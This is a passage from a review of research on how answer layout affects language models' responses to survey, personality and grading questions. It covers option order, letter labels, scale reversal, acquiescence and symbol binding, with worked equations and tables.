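*Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the most varied test of layout. It presents 1,235 opinion questions, each with five reworded answer scales and six option orders, and it uses four label formats. It tests eight open models from four families, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

The base models tended towards primacy and were also sensitive to the labels. Some gave opposite opinions on the same question when only the presentation changed. The primacy is the reverse of what Rupprecht and colleagues found, but they tested only instruction-tuned models, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Primacy in base models also fits Tjuatja and colleagues' interpretation of their positive values, but doesn't prove it, because the models and questions were different.

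Instruction tuning reduced the variance in the answers by about half, which means their standard deviation fell by only about 29%. Kandlinger and colleagues conclude that tuned models can treat equivalent scales as equivalent, but about half of the variance remained.

Their third finding was that, when the options were in random order, tuned models answered more consistently if the options had no labels. The researchers attribute this to conflicts in linking each option to its symbol. Without labels, a model can write out its answer directly. To reply with a letter, it must choose an answer and then find the letter that stands for it in that list, and it can get the second step wrong.

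This seems to conflict with the experiment by Brucks and Toubia, in which GPT-4 favoured the earlier option more strongly when symbols replaced letters. However, the model must still match its answer to a label when the labels are unfamiliar symbols, and they may make the matching harder. Removing labels removes that step. Together, the results suggest that a researcher who wants to avoid letter bias should ask the model to reply with the option's wording, if the replies can still be scored reliably.

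### When reversing the list changed little

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, found almost no overall effect in a different kind of task. They had a model write a short argument for a given position on a debate topic, such as strong agreement with a higher fuel tax. In a second call, the same model read the argument and picked the position it expressed from five options. The score is the share of cases in which the model picked the original position.

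GPT-4o-mini scored 0.570 with the options running from agreement to disagreement and 0.584 with the order reversed. Averaging its answers over five shuffled orders gave a score of 0.569. The standard error of the original score was 0.009, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

Layout can affect answers less in this task than in an opinion question, because the argument contains evidence about the right answer. The score could also hide a bias. If a model favours the first option, putting "Agree strongly" first will make it identify strong agreement more often and strong disagreement less often, and reversing the list will swap these effects. The average over all five positions could then stay the same even though individual answers had changed. Liu and colleagues show that order had little effect on accuracy in this task, but not that GPT-4o-mini had no preference for any place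 in the list.

### Average shifts and flip rates

The average shift and the *flip rate*, the share of items on which the chosen content changes when only the layout changes, both measure a layout effect, but they can give very different results. On a ten-item questionnaire with a five-point scale, for example, reversing the lists might raise five of one model's answers by a point and lower the other five by a point. The average would not move, but the flip rate would be 100%. If another model changed one answer from 1 to 5 and kept the other nine the same, its average would rise by 0.4 points with a flip rate of only 10%.

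The first pattern can arise if some lists begin with the favourable end and others with the unfavourable end, because preferring the first option then raises some scores and lowers others. It can also arise if the model prefers earlier options on some topics and later ones on others.

The chat version of Llama 2 70B may be a real example. Its average change across 271 questions was only −0.5 points (p = 0.745), which implies that the changes on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 25 points. Chance variation between two sets of 50 answers would produce a standard deviation of at most 10. If the formula compares the same option in two places, the answers to many questions moved substantially, and the movements cancelled out.

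Rupprecht and colleagues came closer to measuring a flip rate by counting the questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after the reversal. The distribution was unchanged on 69% of the questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, and none for Llama 3.2 1B. But a question counts as changed even if the model gave one answer 13 times before the reversal and 14 times after, so ordinary randomness makes the reversal look more disruptive than it was. This affects small models most, because their answers vary more when the prompt stays the same.

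The same problem appears in a study of much newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The researchers expanded these into 9,514 prompts by varying the countries and adding sentences about the stakes, and ran each prompt five times with the options in a new random order. In the scenarios about military escalation, the models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of prompts.

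The order changed between runs, but the models also generated their answers partly by chance, so the other 57% is not a flip rate. A model that gave its preferred answer 85% of the time, regardless of the order, would give the same answer in all five runs on about 44% of prompts. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to run each prompt several times in one fixed order and measure how much more often the answers change when the order changes too. If 20% of answers change between runs in the same order and 30% change after a reversal, the order accounts for only the additional 10 percentage points.

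The size of this random component differs between models. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, asked models which of two European parties was further to the right. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, gave probabilities below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 74% of cases, compared with 16% for the open model Qwen3.8-27B. On questions like these, Luna's repeated answers are more likely than Qwen's to stay the same or change nearly all at once, and less likely to shift gradually.

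### Why the results point in different directions

Training is the best-supported explanation for part of the disagreement. Kandlinger and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of the same models under the same conditions, and Tjuatja and colleagues found order effects in opposite directions in the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B. Results from a base model therefore do not reliably predict the order effect in the chatbot built from it.

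Recent tuned models can also differ in which position they favour. In Huang's yes/no experiments, the Claude models leaned towards the answer printed last and the Gemini models slightly towards the first. Those questions had only two possible answers, so the results may not carry over to agreement scales.

Larger models' answers generally change less when the layout changes. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) gave over thirty models value questions from a multilingual survey, varying the order of the answers and the type of symbol beside them. Large, instruction-tuned models were more consistent overall. But a smaller model can be more consistent than a larger one. In the study by Rupprecht and colleagues, Mistral 7B kept the same distribution of answers on 68% of questions after the reversal, almost as many as Gemini 1.5 Pro and many more than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

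The number of options also matters, but its effect is hard to measure. Rupprecht and colleagues found fewer identical distributions on ten-point scales than on four-point scales for nearly all of their models. Some of that drop would occur without any order effect, because 25 answers spread over ten options are less likely to produce the same counts twice.

Longer scales can also hide a preference for the middle position. When a scale has an odd number of options, reversing it leaves the middle option in place, so a model that always picks the middle, regardless of its wording, would appear perfectly stable. Rupprecht and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their models chose the middle option of an eleven-point scale significantly more often than any other. Detecting this preference requires orders that move the middle option, but a shuffled agreement scale is odd to read.

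Which question is asked may matter as much as any of these factors. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, every model gave the same answer to some questions in every layout, while answers to others varied both between models and within a single model. Order effects will therefore be larger in a questionnaire with more questions that models answer inconsistently, which could explain why two studies of similar models get different results.

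## What happens when the agreement scale or the statement is reversed?

Reversing the agreement scale should leave a model's score unchanged, but the score can shift if the model tends to pick a particular number or line in the list of options. Reversing the statement should produce the opposite answer. If the model agrees with both versions, it may be showing acquiescence, a tendency to agree regardless of what the statement says.

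### Reversing the scale of a personality inventory

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) proposed an early test of scale reversal in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*. They argued that personality scores should not depend on the direction of the scale, a property called *option-order symmetry*. They gave ChatGPT and the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter chat versions of Llama 2 an inventory of 300 statements, with 60 for each of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

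The researchers took three prompts from earlier papers. One had a lettered list starting with "(A). Very Accurate", and another had a numbered list starting with "1 = Very much like me". The third had no list and stated only that 1 meant agree and 5 meant disagree. To reverse the lettered list, the researchers put "very inaccurate" first and gave it the letter A, so the option's position and letter changed together. In the prompt without a list, they swapped the meanings of 1 and 5.

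Each model was given 15 significance tests of option order, three for each trait. The differences were significant in 8 tests for the largest Llama model, 11 for the middle one and 13 for the smallest. For ChatGPT, they were significant in 29 of 30 tests, 15 of which tested the wording of the prompt. By contrast, Robie and colleagues found that people's scores on a personality inventory barely depended on the order of the options.

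These counts may not measure the effect of reversing the options, because Gupta and colleagues describe the order tests as comparing the three reversed prompts with one another, not with their originals. If that description is accurate, the 15 tests measured the effect of prompt wording a second time. The average scores are better evidence. Reversing the options lowered ChatGPT's extraversion score from 4.57 to 4.02 with the lettered list, but raised it from 3.22 to 3.72 with the numbered list and from 2.47 to 3.60 without a list.

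The largest of these changes has two opposite explanations. Without a list, ChatGPT's two averages for each trait add up to about 6 (between 5.90 and 6.17), so they lie almost equally far above and below the midpoint of 3. This would happen if ChatGPT gave the same numbers whatever they meant and the researchers converted the answers to a common scale. It would also happen if ChatGPT followed the new meanings perfectly and the researchers did not convert its answers. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the conversion explicitly.

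They may also have skipped the usual recoding of reverse-keyed statements. With the reversed lettered list, Llama 2 13B scored 4.00 on neuroticism with a standard deviation of zero. Nearly half of the neuroticism statements are reverse-keyed, so with recoding, the model would have had to answer 4 to every forward-keyed statement and 2 to every reverse-keyed one. It more likely gave the same answer to all 60 statements. The study introduced a useful test, but its scores are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

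In *LMLPA* (2024), reversing the rating scale changed 16 of GPT-4 Turbo's 44 answers (36%) to a Big Five questionnaire. Cohen's weighted kappa between the two sets of answers was 0.40, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means chance agreement. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its answers, to zero and attributed every change to the scale. However, models can give different answers to the same prompt even at that setting, so some of the 16 might have changed without the reversal.

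### Subtracting ordinary disagreement

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, corrected for this in a study of models used as judges. A judge model reads a text, usually written by another model, and grades it on a numbered scale. The researchers kept the grading criteria the same but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". On a five-point scale, they then subtracted each reversed score from 6 to convert it back.

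They ran every judge three times at temperature zero, twice with the normal scale and once with the reversed one, and calculated

excess = repeat agreement − agreement across directions.

Repeat agreement is the share of texts that received the same score in both normal runs. Agreement across directions is the share that received the same score under the normal and reversed scales, after conversion. The excess is the additional disagreement when the scale is reversed.

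The table shows five of their seven judges on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries.

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Agreement across directions | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 2.7 |

Reversing the scale affects Gemma's scores more than GPT-5.4's, although the two models have about the same agreement across directions. Gemma almost always repeats its scores when the scale stays the same, so the reversal accounts for most of its disagreement across directions. GPT-5.4's scores often differ even when the scale stays the same, and reversing it adds only a quarter as much disagreement as it does for Gemma.

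Across seven judges and five sets of texts, the excess was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations, including 30 where it was above two percentage points, and zero in the other. A larger model was not necessarily more robust. The 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had a larger excess than the 27-billion version on four of the five sets.

The excess does not exactly separate disagreement caused by the scale from disagreement caused by chance, and it depends partly on which direction is repeated. In a check on part of the SummEval data, GPT-4o-mini agreed with itself 90.2% of the time under the normal scale and 86.6% under the reversed one. Using the average of the two reduced its excess from 25.2 to 23.4 points.

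A model judging a text, like one answering a questionnaire, has to express a verdict as a number whose meaning the prompt defines. But a judge has a text to examine, and these judges had to write out their reasoning before giving a score. Having something to check against may make them less sensitive to the direction of the scale. Six of the seven judges had their smallest excess on factual consistency, which they could check against the source document, and their largest on coherence or relevance. A personality statement offers nothing to check, so answers to it might be more sensitive. Kim and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, and it does not fit all their results, because judgements of safety were among the most affected even though their criteria were fairly explicit.

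Like a flip rate, the excess doesn't show which way the scores moved or whether their average changed. The correction is therefore more useful for questionnaire research than the percentages, which may not apply to personality or attitude scores.

In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) turned questions about gender stereotypes into statements such as "The boy is bad at math" and asked three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters how far they agreed. The agreement scales had 2, 4, 5, 9 or 10 points, and each was presented in both directions. Scale length affected the distribution of answers more than direction did, but neither systematically affected the bias scores.

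Individual answers may still have changed. For each question, the researchers scored one statement about the male character and one about the female character, counting agreement as stereotyped for one and counter-stereotyped for the other. A general shift towards agreement would therefore largely cancel out. They found similar cancellation in the answers to ambiguous questions, where average bias scores were near zero even though many answers were at both extremes.

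### Separating the trait from the bias

Cancellation can hide a change in the answers, but researchers can also use it to measure bias. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) bases its analysis on this cancellation. The paper treats each answer as the sum of a trait, a response bias and random error. A more neurotic respondent gives a higher answer to "I worry about things" and a lower one to the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool", while the bias shifts both answers in the same direction.

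If the random errors average out over many statements, then before any recoding

forward mean = trait + bias

reverse mean = (2 × midpoint − trait) + bias.

The part in brackets is the trait value reflected around the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3, so a trait value of 4 becomes 2.

Subtracting the reverse mean from the forward mean removes the bias and leaves twice the distance between the trait and the midpoint. Adding the means removes the trait and leaves twice the midpoint plus twice the bias. This gives

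trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2

bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint.

Suppose a model averages 3.8 on the forward-keyed statements and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. Half the difference between these averages is 0.2, so the model's trait score is 3.2, only slightly above the midpoint. Half their sum is 3.6, so the bias is +0.6, which means the model's answers are 0.6 points too high on both kinds of statement.

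This model would score 3.8 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed statements and 2.6 on one with only reverse-keyed statements, since recoding turns 3.4 into 6 − 3.4. It would seem clearly high on the trait in the first and below average in the second. The gap of 1.2 points is twice the bias.

Most questionnaires contain a mixture. It follows from the equations that, if p is the share of reverse-keyed statements, the score after recoding is

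score = trait + bias × (1 − 2p).

With a quarter of the statements reverse-keyed, the model in the example scores 3.5. With half of them reverse-keyed, the bias cancels and the score is 3.2. A researcher could therefore produce almost any score between 2.6 and 3.8 by choosing which statements to include.

If every statement has the same answer list, "bias" here combines any preferences for agreeing, for a particular number and for a particular line of the list. The equations remove the combined effect of these preferences from the trait estimate but do not separate them.

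Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had already measured "agree bias" on a 50-item inventory by subtracting the recoded mean for reverse statements from the mean for forward statements. The difference was close to zero on average in people, 0.6 in GPT-4, and 1.5 in both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. These values are twice the bias in the equations above, so GPT-4's answers were about 0.3 points too high and the other two models' answers about 0.75 points too high. GPT-4's agree bias was larger than that of 89% of people, but it was not statistically significant.

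### What separates one model from another

Meyer and colleagues applied the equations to 56 models trained to follow instructions. Forty-six were openly available and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary and included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered the 300 statements of a Big Five inventory, with every statement in a separate conversation. Between 40% and 60% of the statements for each trait were reverse-keyed. The researchers compared the results with the answers of 20,993 people.

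The main test correlates respondents' forward means with their reverse means, again before recoding. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means will have low reverse means, so the correlation will be negative. It will be positive if they differ mainly in bias, because those with high forward means will also have high reverse means.

| Trait | Correlation in people | Correlation in models |
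|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

The correlation also gives an estimate of how much of the difference between respondents comes from bias. Assuming that trait and bias are independent and leaving out random error, the correlation equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, divided by their sum. Rearranging this gives

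share due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2.

For neuroticism, bias accounts for (1 − 0.82) / 2 = 9% of the variance between people and (1 + 0.68) / 2 = 84% of the variance between models. Across the five traits, it accounts for 9 to 16% of the variance in people and 81 to 90% in models.

Five of the models gave the same number for all 300 statements, which is the most extreme bias possible. Without them, the correlations fall to between +0.55 and +0.74, so bias still accounts for at least 78% of the variance. The correlations hardly changed when the researchers left out the reverse-keyed statements that contained a negation, so difficulty with negation does not explain them either.

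The 81 to 90% is a share of the differences between models' forward scores, not of any one model's score. If every model had a bias of +0.6, all their forward scores would be inflated, but the bias would explain none of the differences between them. The share also depends on how much the models differ in the trait. These models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, so even moderate differences in bias could account for most of the variance. The share would be lower among models whose personalities really differed widely.

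The bias was larger in most models than in people. Larger open models had only slightly less bias than smaller ones, and the relationship with size was not significant for any trait. Proprietary models had less bias than open ones, with about as much as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion. Every model had more bias than the "average human", but that is a very demanding benchmark because averaging over thousands of people cancels most of their individual biases.

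### When a consistent questionnaire is a warning

Psychologists usually check a questionnaire's *internal consistency*, which is high if, for example, people who agree with one extraversion statement tend to agree with the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items. Values above about 0.8 normally count as good.

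A shared tendency to agree or disagree can also make answers look consistent. If one model agrees with everything and another disagrees with everything, scores on all the forward-keyed items rise and fall together across the two models, even if the items have nothing in common. On a balanced questionnaire, after the reverse-keyed items are recoded, the bias still makes items keyed the same way rise and fall together, but when two items are keyed in opposite directions, it makes one rise as the other falls. These effects nearly cancel, so the remaining consistency comes mostly from the trait.

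Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks with different shares of reverse-keyed items. Five were the Big Five scales, and the others measured attitudes to risk, some through behavioural tasks such as choices between lotteries. In these tasks, an item counts as reverse-keyed if the risky option is labelled A instead of B. The correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and internal consistency was −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people.

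On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had high internal consistency, with an alpha between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally suggest a very reliable test. On balanced scales, alpha fell to around zero, and on one behavioural task it was −0.52. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on the unbalanced scales but much more consistent on the balanced ones. High internal consistency is therefore no evidence that a questionnaire measures a trait in models, unless the questionnaire contains enough reverse-keyed items.

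The gap between scores from forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items was about 70% larger on the risk scales than on the personality scales. The researchers suggest this may be because models saw more material about personality tests in training. Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 also had substantial gaps, so the effect is not limited to small or old models.

### Why reversing every scale is not enough

Meyer and colleagues also checked whether the pattern depended on how they asked the questions. They repeated the test on the open models under ten conditions, varying the direction of the scale, whether the model could see earlier items, and whether they read its answer from the text or from the token probabilities. The correlation between reverse-keyed items and internal consistency stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, so reversing the scale on every item did not remove the pattern.

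Suppose a model tends to choose the number 5. When 5 means strong agreement, this makes the model agree with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements alike. If the researcher reverses every scale so that 5 means strong disagreement, the bias changes sign and the model disagrees with both kinds of statement instead.

Reversing the scale on only half of the items might work better. The preference for the number 5 would then produce agreement on one half and disagreement on the other, so it would largely cancel out in the average. This would be much easier than writing a good opposite for every statement. Meyer and colleagues suggest the idea but have not tested it. It would not remove the bias of a model that prefers to agree whatever number stands for agreement, because that model would agree in both halves.

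### What the two equations leave out

Both equations assume that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements are exact opposites. This is even less safe for a language model than for people, because many items assume that the respondent has a body or a social life. Meyer and colleagues give the example "I like to go to parties". A model might disagree with both this statement and "I avoid crowds" because it has no experience of either. The equations would count these answers as a negative bias, or a preference for the low end of the scale, even though they depend on what the statements say.

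Reverse-keyed items may also be harder for models. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) asked 14 models to predict the answers of Lithuanian employees. The models gave a probability for every answer option instead of writing a reply. Twelve were less certain about the reverse-keyed items than the forward-keyed ones, and all 14 matched the employees' answers less well on the reverse-keyed items. If a model partly misreads the reverse-keyed statements, half the difference between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means will put the trait too close to the midpoint, and half their sum will include some of the misreading as bias.

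Another problem is *social desirability*, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A respondent who wants to seem calm will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool". A respondent who really is calm would answer the same way, so the equations count these answers as low neuroticism in both cases. Balancing the statements does not remove this effect. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that GPT-4's personality scores became more flattering when it could identify the questions as a personality test. Reversing all the items reduced the average change from 0.81 to 0.38 points.

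Meyer and colleagues list other limits. Ten proprietary models are too few for separate statistical conclusions, even though they are the ones most people use. The study covers only personality and risk, so the results may not hold for political or moral questionnaires. The researchers tested no base models and used only temperature zero. Their statistical model has no term for a preference for the middle or the extremes of a scale, which would require a more complicated design to detect.

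Models can still have stable differences in how they respond to content, apart from bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) asked models to rate words on qualities such as morality and emotional tone, and separated three sources of variation: the judgement all the models shared, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, and each model's own reaction to particular words. The third accounted for between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variance, depending on the quality. However, word ratings are not personality traits, and this finding does not show that scores from existing questionnaires are valid.

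The result also depends on treating each model as one respondent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked models to answer a workplace survey as particular employees, using profiles of real people. Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively within each of the 31 models they checked, as they do in people. This does not necessarily conflict with the positive correlations between models. A model probably has roughly the same bias when answering as each of 30 employees, while the employees' attitudes vary with their profiles. The bias would then shift all the answers but explain little of the difference between employees, and it would show up when researchers compare models.

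### Is the bias a tendency to agree?

Meyer and colleagues found that some models had a positive bias, towards the high end of the scale, and others a negative bias, towards the low end. Acquiescence can't be the whole explanation, because it would give nearly all the models a positive bias. It would otherwise be the natural explanation, since human respondents are known for it and chatbots have a reputation for agreeing with their users. Each model's bias was fairly stable in size and direction within one questionnaire, but less so between different kinds of test.

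Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a weak lean towards agreement. They averaged the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers before recoding (half the sum in the bias equation) and compared the result with the real employees' average. The difference was positive for 29 of 37 models but averaged only 0.24 standard deviations, ranging from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite. Sonnet 5 had leaned towards affirming when Huang tested it with the letters A and B, so a model's lean in one format may not predict its lean in another.

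Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for acquiescence directly. He gave five models classification tasks based on legal texts in English, German and Polish, and worded each question in several ways. A neutral version asked the model to choose between two descriptions, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other versions asked whether the model agreed that a clause was valid, or whether it disagreed. An acquiescent model should say yes too often to both of these questions.

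Braun concluded that in English the models were biased towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, and found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. When asked "Do you agree?", all five models answered "no" 29% to 187% more often than they had chosen the second description in the neutral version. When asked "Do you disagree?", four of the five again answered "no" more often than they had chosen the second description.

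However, the comparison for "Do you disagree?" uses the wrong baseline. Someone who thinks a clause is valid should answer "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so the number of "no" answers should match the number of times the model chose the *first* description. All five models answered "no" less often than that. For example, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first description 2,915 times but answered "no" only 1,390 times.

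Comparing the two yes/no questions directly doesn't require the neutral version. A consistent respondent's yes answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" should add up to 100%, as in Huang's test with "approve" and "oppose". The table applies this check to Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions.

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
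| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 98% |

By this measure, four of the models leaned towards "yes", and GPT-4o was close to neutral. In Polish, the sums for all five models were above 100%. The apparent lean towards "no" may have come partly from the neutral version, which always listed the same description first. If the models preferred the first option, they would have chosen that description too often in the neutral version, and almost any other way of asking would have seemed to make them more negative.

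The sums do not establish acquiescence either. Every yes/no prompt put "Yes" before "No", so a preference for the first word would have the same effect as a preference for agreeing. Some models may also have misread the double negative in "disagree that this clause is valid". Llama 3.3 70B said yes to that question 92% of the time, far more often than its other answers would suggest. Legal classification also has correct answers, unlike attitude questions.

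Huang warns against treating a preference for the word "yes" or "no" as a general tendency to agree or disagree, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no" is one example. Some models may be acquiescent in some formats, but acquiescence does not explain why other models lean the opposite way on the same questionnaire.

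## Why do models have these preferences?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which could all be true at once. A model may assign some labels a higher probability than others, independently of the question. It may select an answer but attach the wrong label to it. The layout may determine the answer when the content barely favors any option. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot may also add or remove a preference.

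### Some labels are likelier than others

Models learn by predicting the next token, so they learn how common each token is. "A" is a word as well as a letter, and many English sentences begin with it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that this was why models so often chose the option labelled A. They tested this by replacing the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and randomizing the order and labels as before. Small models then preferred I to A.

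They also tried letters that are about equally common, starting with R, S, N and L. Label bias was significant on somewhat fewer questions than with A and B, but without a label that stood out, the models' position bias increased substantially. These experiments are good evidence that letter frequency mattered in the models tested, which were small and mid-sized base models from 2023 or earlier.

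Frequency cannot explain every label preference. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave 20 models exam questions and moved all the correct answers to each letter in turn. If models preferred common letters, they should all have scored best when the answer was A. LLaMA 30B did, scoring 68.2% when the answer was A and 41.2% when it was D. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best at C, and an instruction-tuned version of Falcon 40B scored 69.1% at D and 38.3% at A. Models of different sizes trained on the same data also differed in which letter they preferred. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D rather than favouring A.

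In these tests, moving an answer changed both its letter and its position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two effects by shuffling the letters, so that B could label any option, and then by removing the letters and asking for the text of the answer. To measure bias, they calculated the model's accuracy separately for each correct letter, then took the standard deviation across the letters. A model that favoured no letter would have a standard deviation near zero. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and ARC, a set of school science questions.

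| Options | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 5.5 | 3.3 | 67.2% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 | 63.9% |
| No letters | 1.0 | 0.6 | 66.7% |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed the spread, so a preference for a particular position was not the main cause. Removing the letters nearly eliminated the spread. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the bias came mainly from the letters themselves, and they found the same in most of the other models. The position bias that remained without letters was irregular, marginal in LLaMA 13B but pronounced in LLaMA 30B. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on both benchmarks, which suggests that the letter and position preferences had partly cancelled each other out.

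The last row of the table has another possible explanation. Removing the letters removes any preference for a letter, but the model also no longer has to match its answer to a letter. The drop from 5.5 to 1.0 would also occur if the model often got that match wrong.

### Matching an answer to its label

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) gave the name *symbol binding* to the ability to associate each option with its symbol. They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it chose A, pizza. When they reversed the list, it still chose A, which was now French beans.

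To compare models, the researchers presented each question in every possible order and recorded the content of the option the model chose. A model's score is the share of orders in which it made its most common choice. A four-option question has 24 orders, and each option is labeled A in six of them. A model that always answers A therefore chooses each option six times and scores 25%, while one that always chooses the same content scores 100%, even if it is wrong.

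On 100 science questions, GPT-3 scored about half as well as two models built from it: Codex, which was trained further on code, and the largest InstructGPT, which was trained further to follow instructions. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code teaches binding, the ability to link each answer to its label, because programs constantly use names and index numbers to refer to other things. But a version of GPT-2 trained on code scored little better than the original, so code alone was not enough.

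*Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) applied the idea to personality questionnaires. If a model is poor at linking letters to options, the letter it chooses is weak evidence of which description it would have chosen, so the researchers used the text of the options instead. Kandlinger and colleagues found that tuned models answer more consistently without labels, which also fits this explanation.

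Xue, Hu and colleagues, in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024), attribute the bias that remains after fine-tuning mainly to weak binding. They tested this by checking whether models with better binding scores were also less biased. The test is partly circular, because a model with perfect binding and a very strong preference for A would also choose different content when the options were reordered, and so would get a low binding score. Distinguishing a binding error from a letter preference requires evidence about what happens inside the model before it produces the letter.

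### What happens inside the model

A model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from one part of the text to another. In *activation patching*, researchers copy the internal state of a head or layer from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested three small open models. To separate the ability to match an answer to its letter from knowledge of the answer, it used questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four labelled colours. In Olmo 7B Instruct, layer 24 of 32 had the decisive effect on which letter the model chose, and a single attention head accounted for that effect.

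The same study found some evidence for both explanations. At layer 20 of 28, Qwen 2.5 1.5B favoured A fairly strongly, perhaps because A is so common, but this preference had mostly disappeared two layers later. When the labels were unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. They switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers (layer 29 in Olmo). Unusual labels therefore leave the model fewer layers in which to correct a mistake. This may be why they sometimes increase position bias, though Wiegreffe and colleagues did not test this explanation.

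They also tracked the skill during training and found that the base version of Olmo went from near-chance to near-perfect performance on the colour questions between 80,000 and 100,000 steps. All the fully trained models they tested could name the colour when asked directly, so those that failed on the lettered version were failing at the format.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) give the clearest evidence, in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, that models choose an option and label it in separate steps. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's answer from its internal states as it processed a question. In both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B, the classifiers could identify the position of the chosen option soon after the last option, before the prompt reached the word "Answer". When the researchers reassigned the letters without changing the order of the contents, the early signal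 still identified the right content but no longer the right letter. The classifiers could identify the letter only near the point where the model had to produce it.

A preference for a position could therefore affect the choice of content, while a preference for a letter could affect the later step. This account is plausible but not demonstrated, because Wong and colleagues did not measure either bias. They did find that both models represented the first option differently from all the others, and they suggest this is because a model has nothing to compare the first option with when it reads it. Llama's internal representation of a label depended mostly on the label's place in the list, whereas Qwen's combined place with alphabetical order, so two models could both favour an option labelled A on the first line for different reasons.

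Other work suggests that models choose answers in several ways. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes attention heads that select an option by attending to its content, unlike the "correct letter heads" found in earlier research, which attend to the labels. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found that models answering questions about images were more accurate with sets of labels for which certain heads attended more decisively to one label. This is a correlation, but it may explain why changing only the labels can change the answers.

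### When the content does not decide

Even a strong preference for a letter or position might have little effect on a question that the model can answer confidently. A simple way to express this for two options is

log-odds of an option = support from its content + push from the layout,

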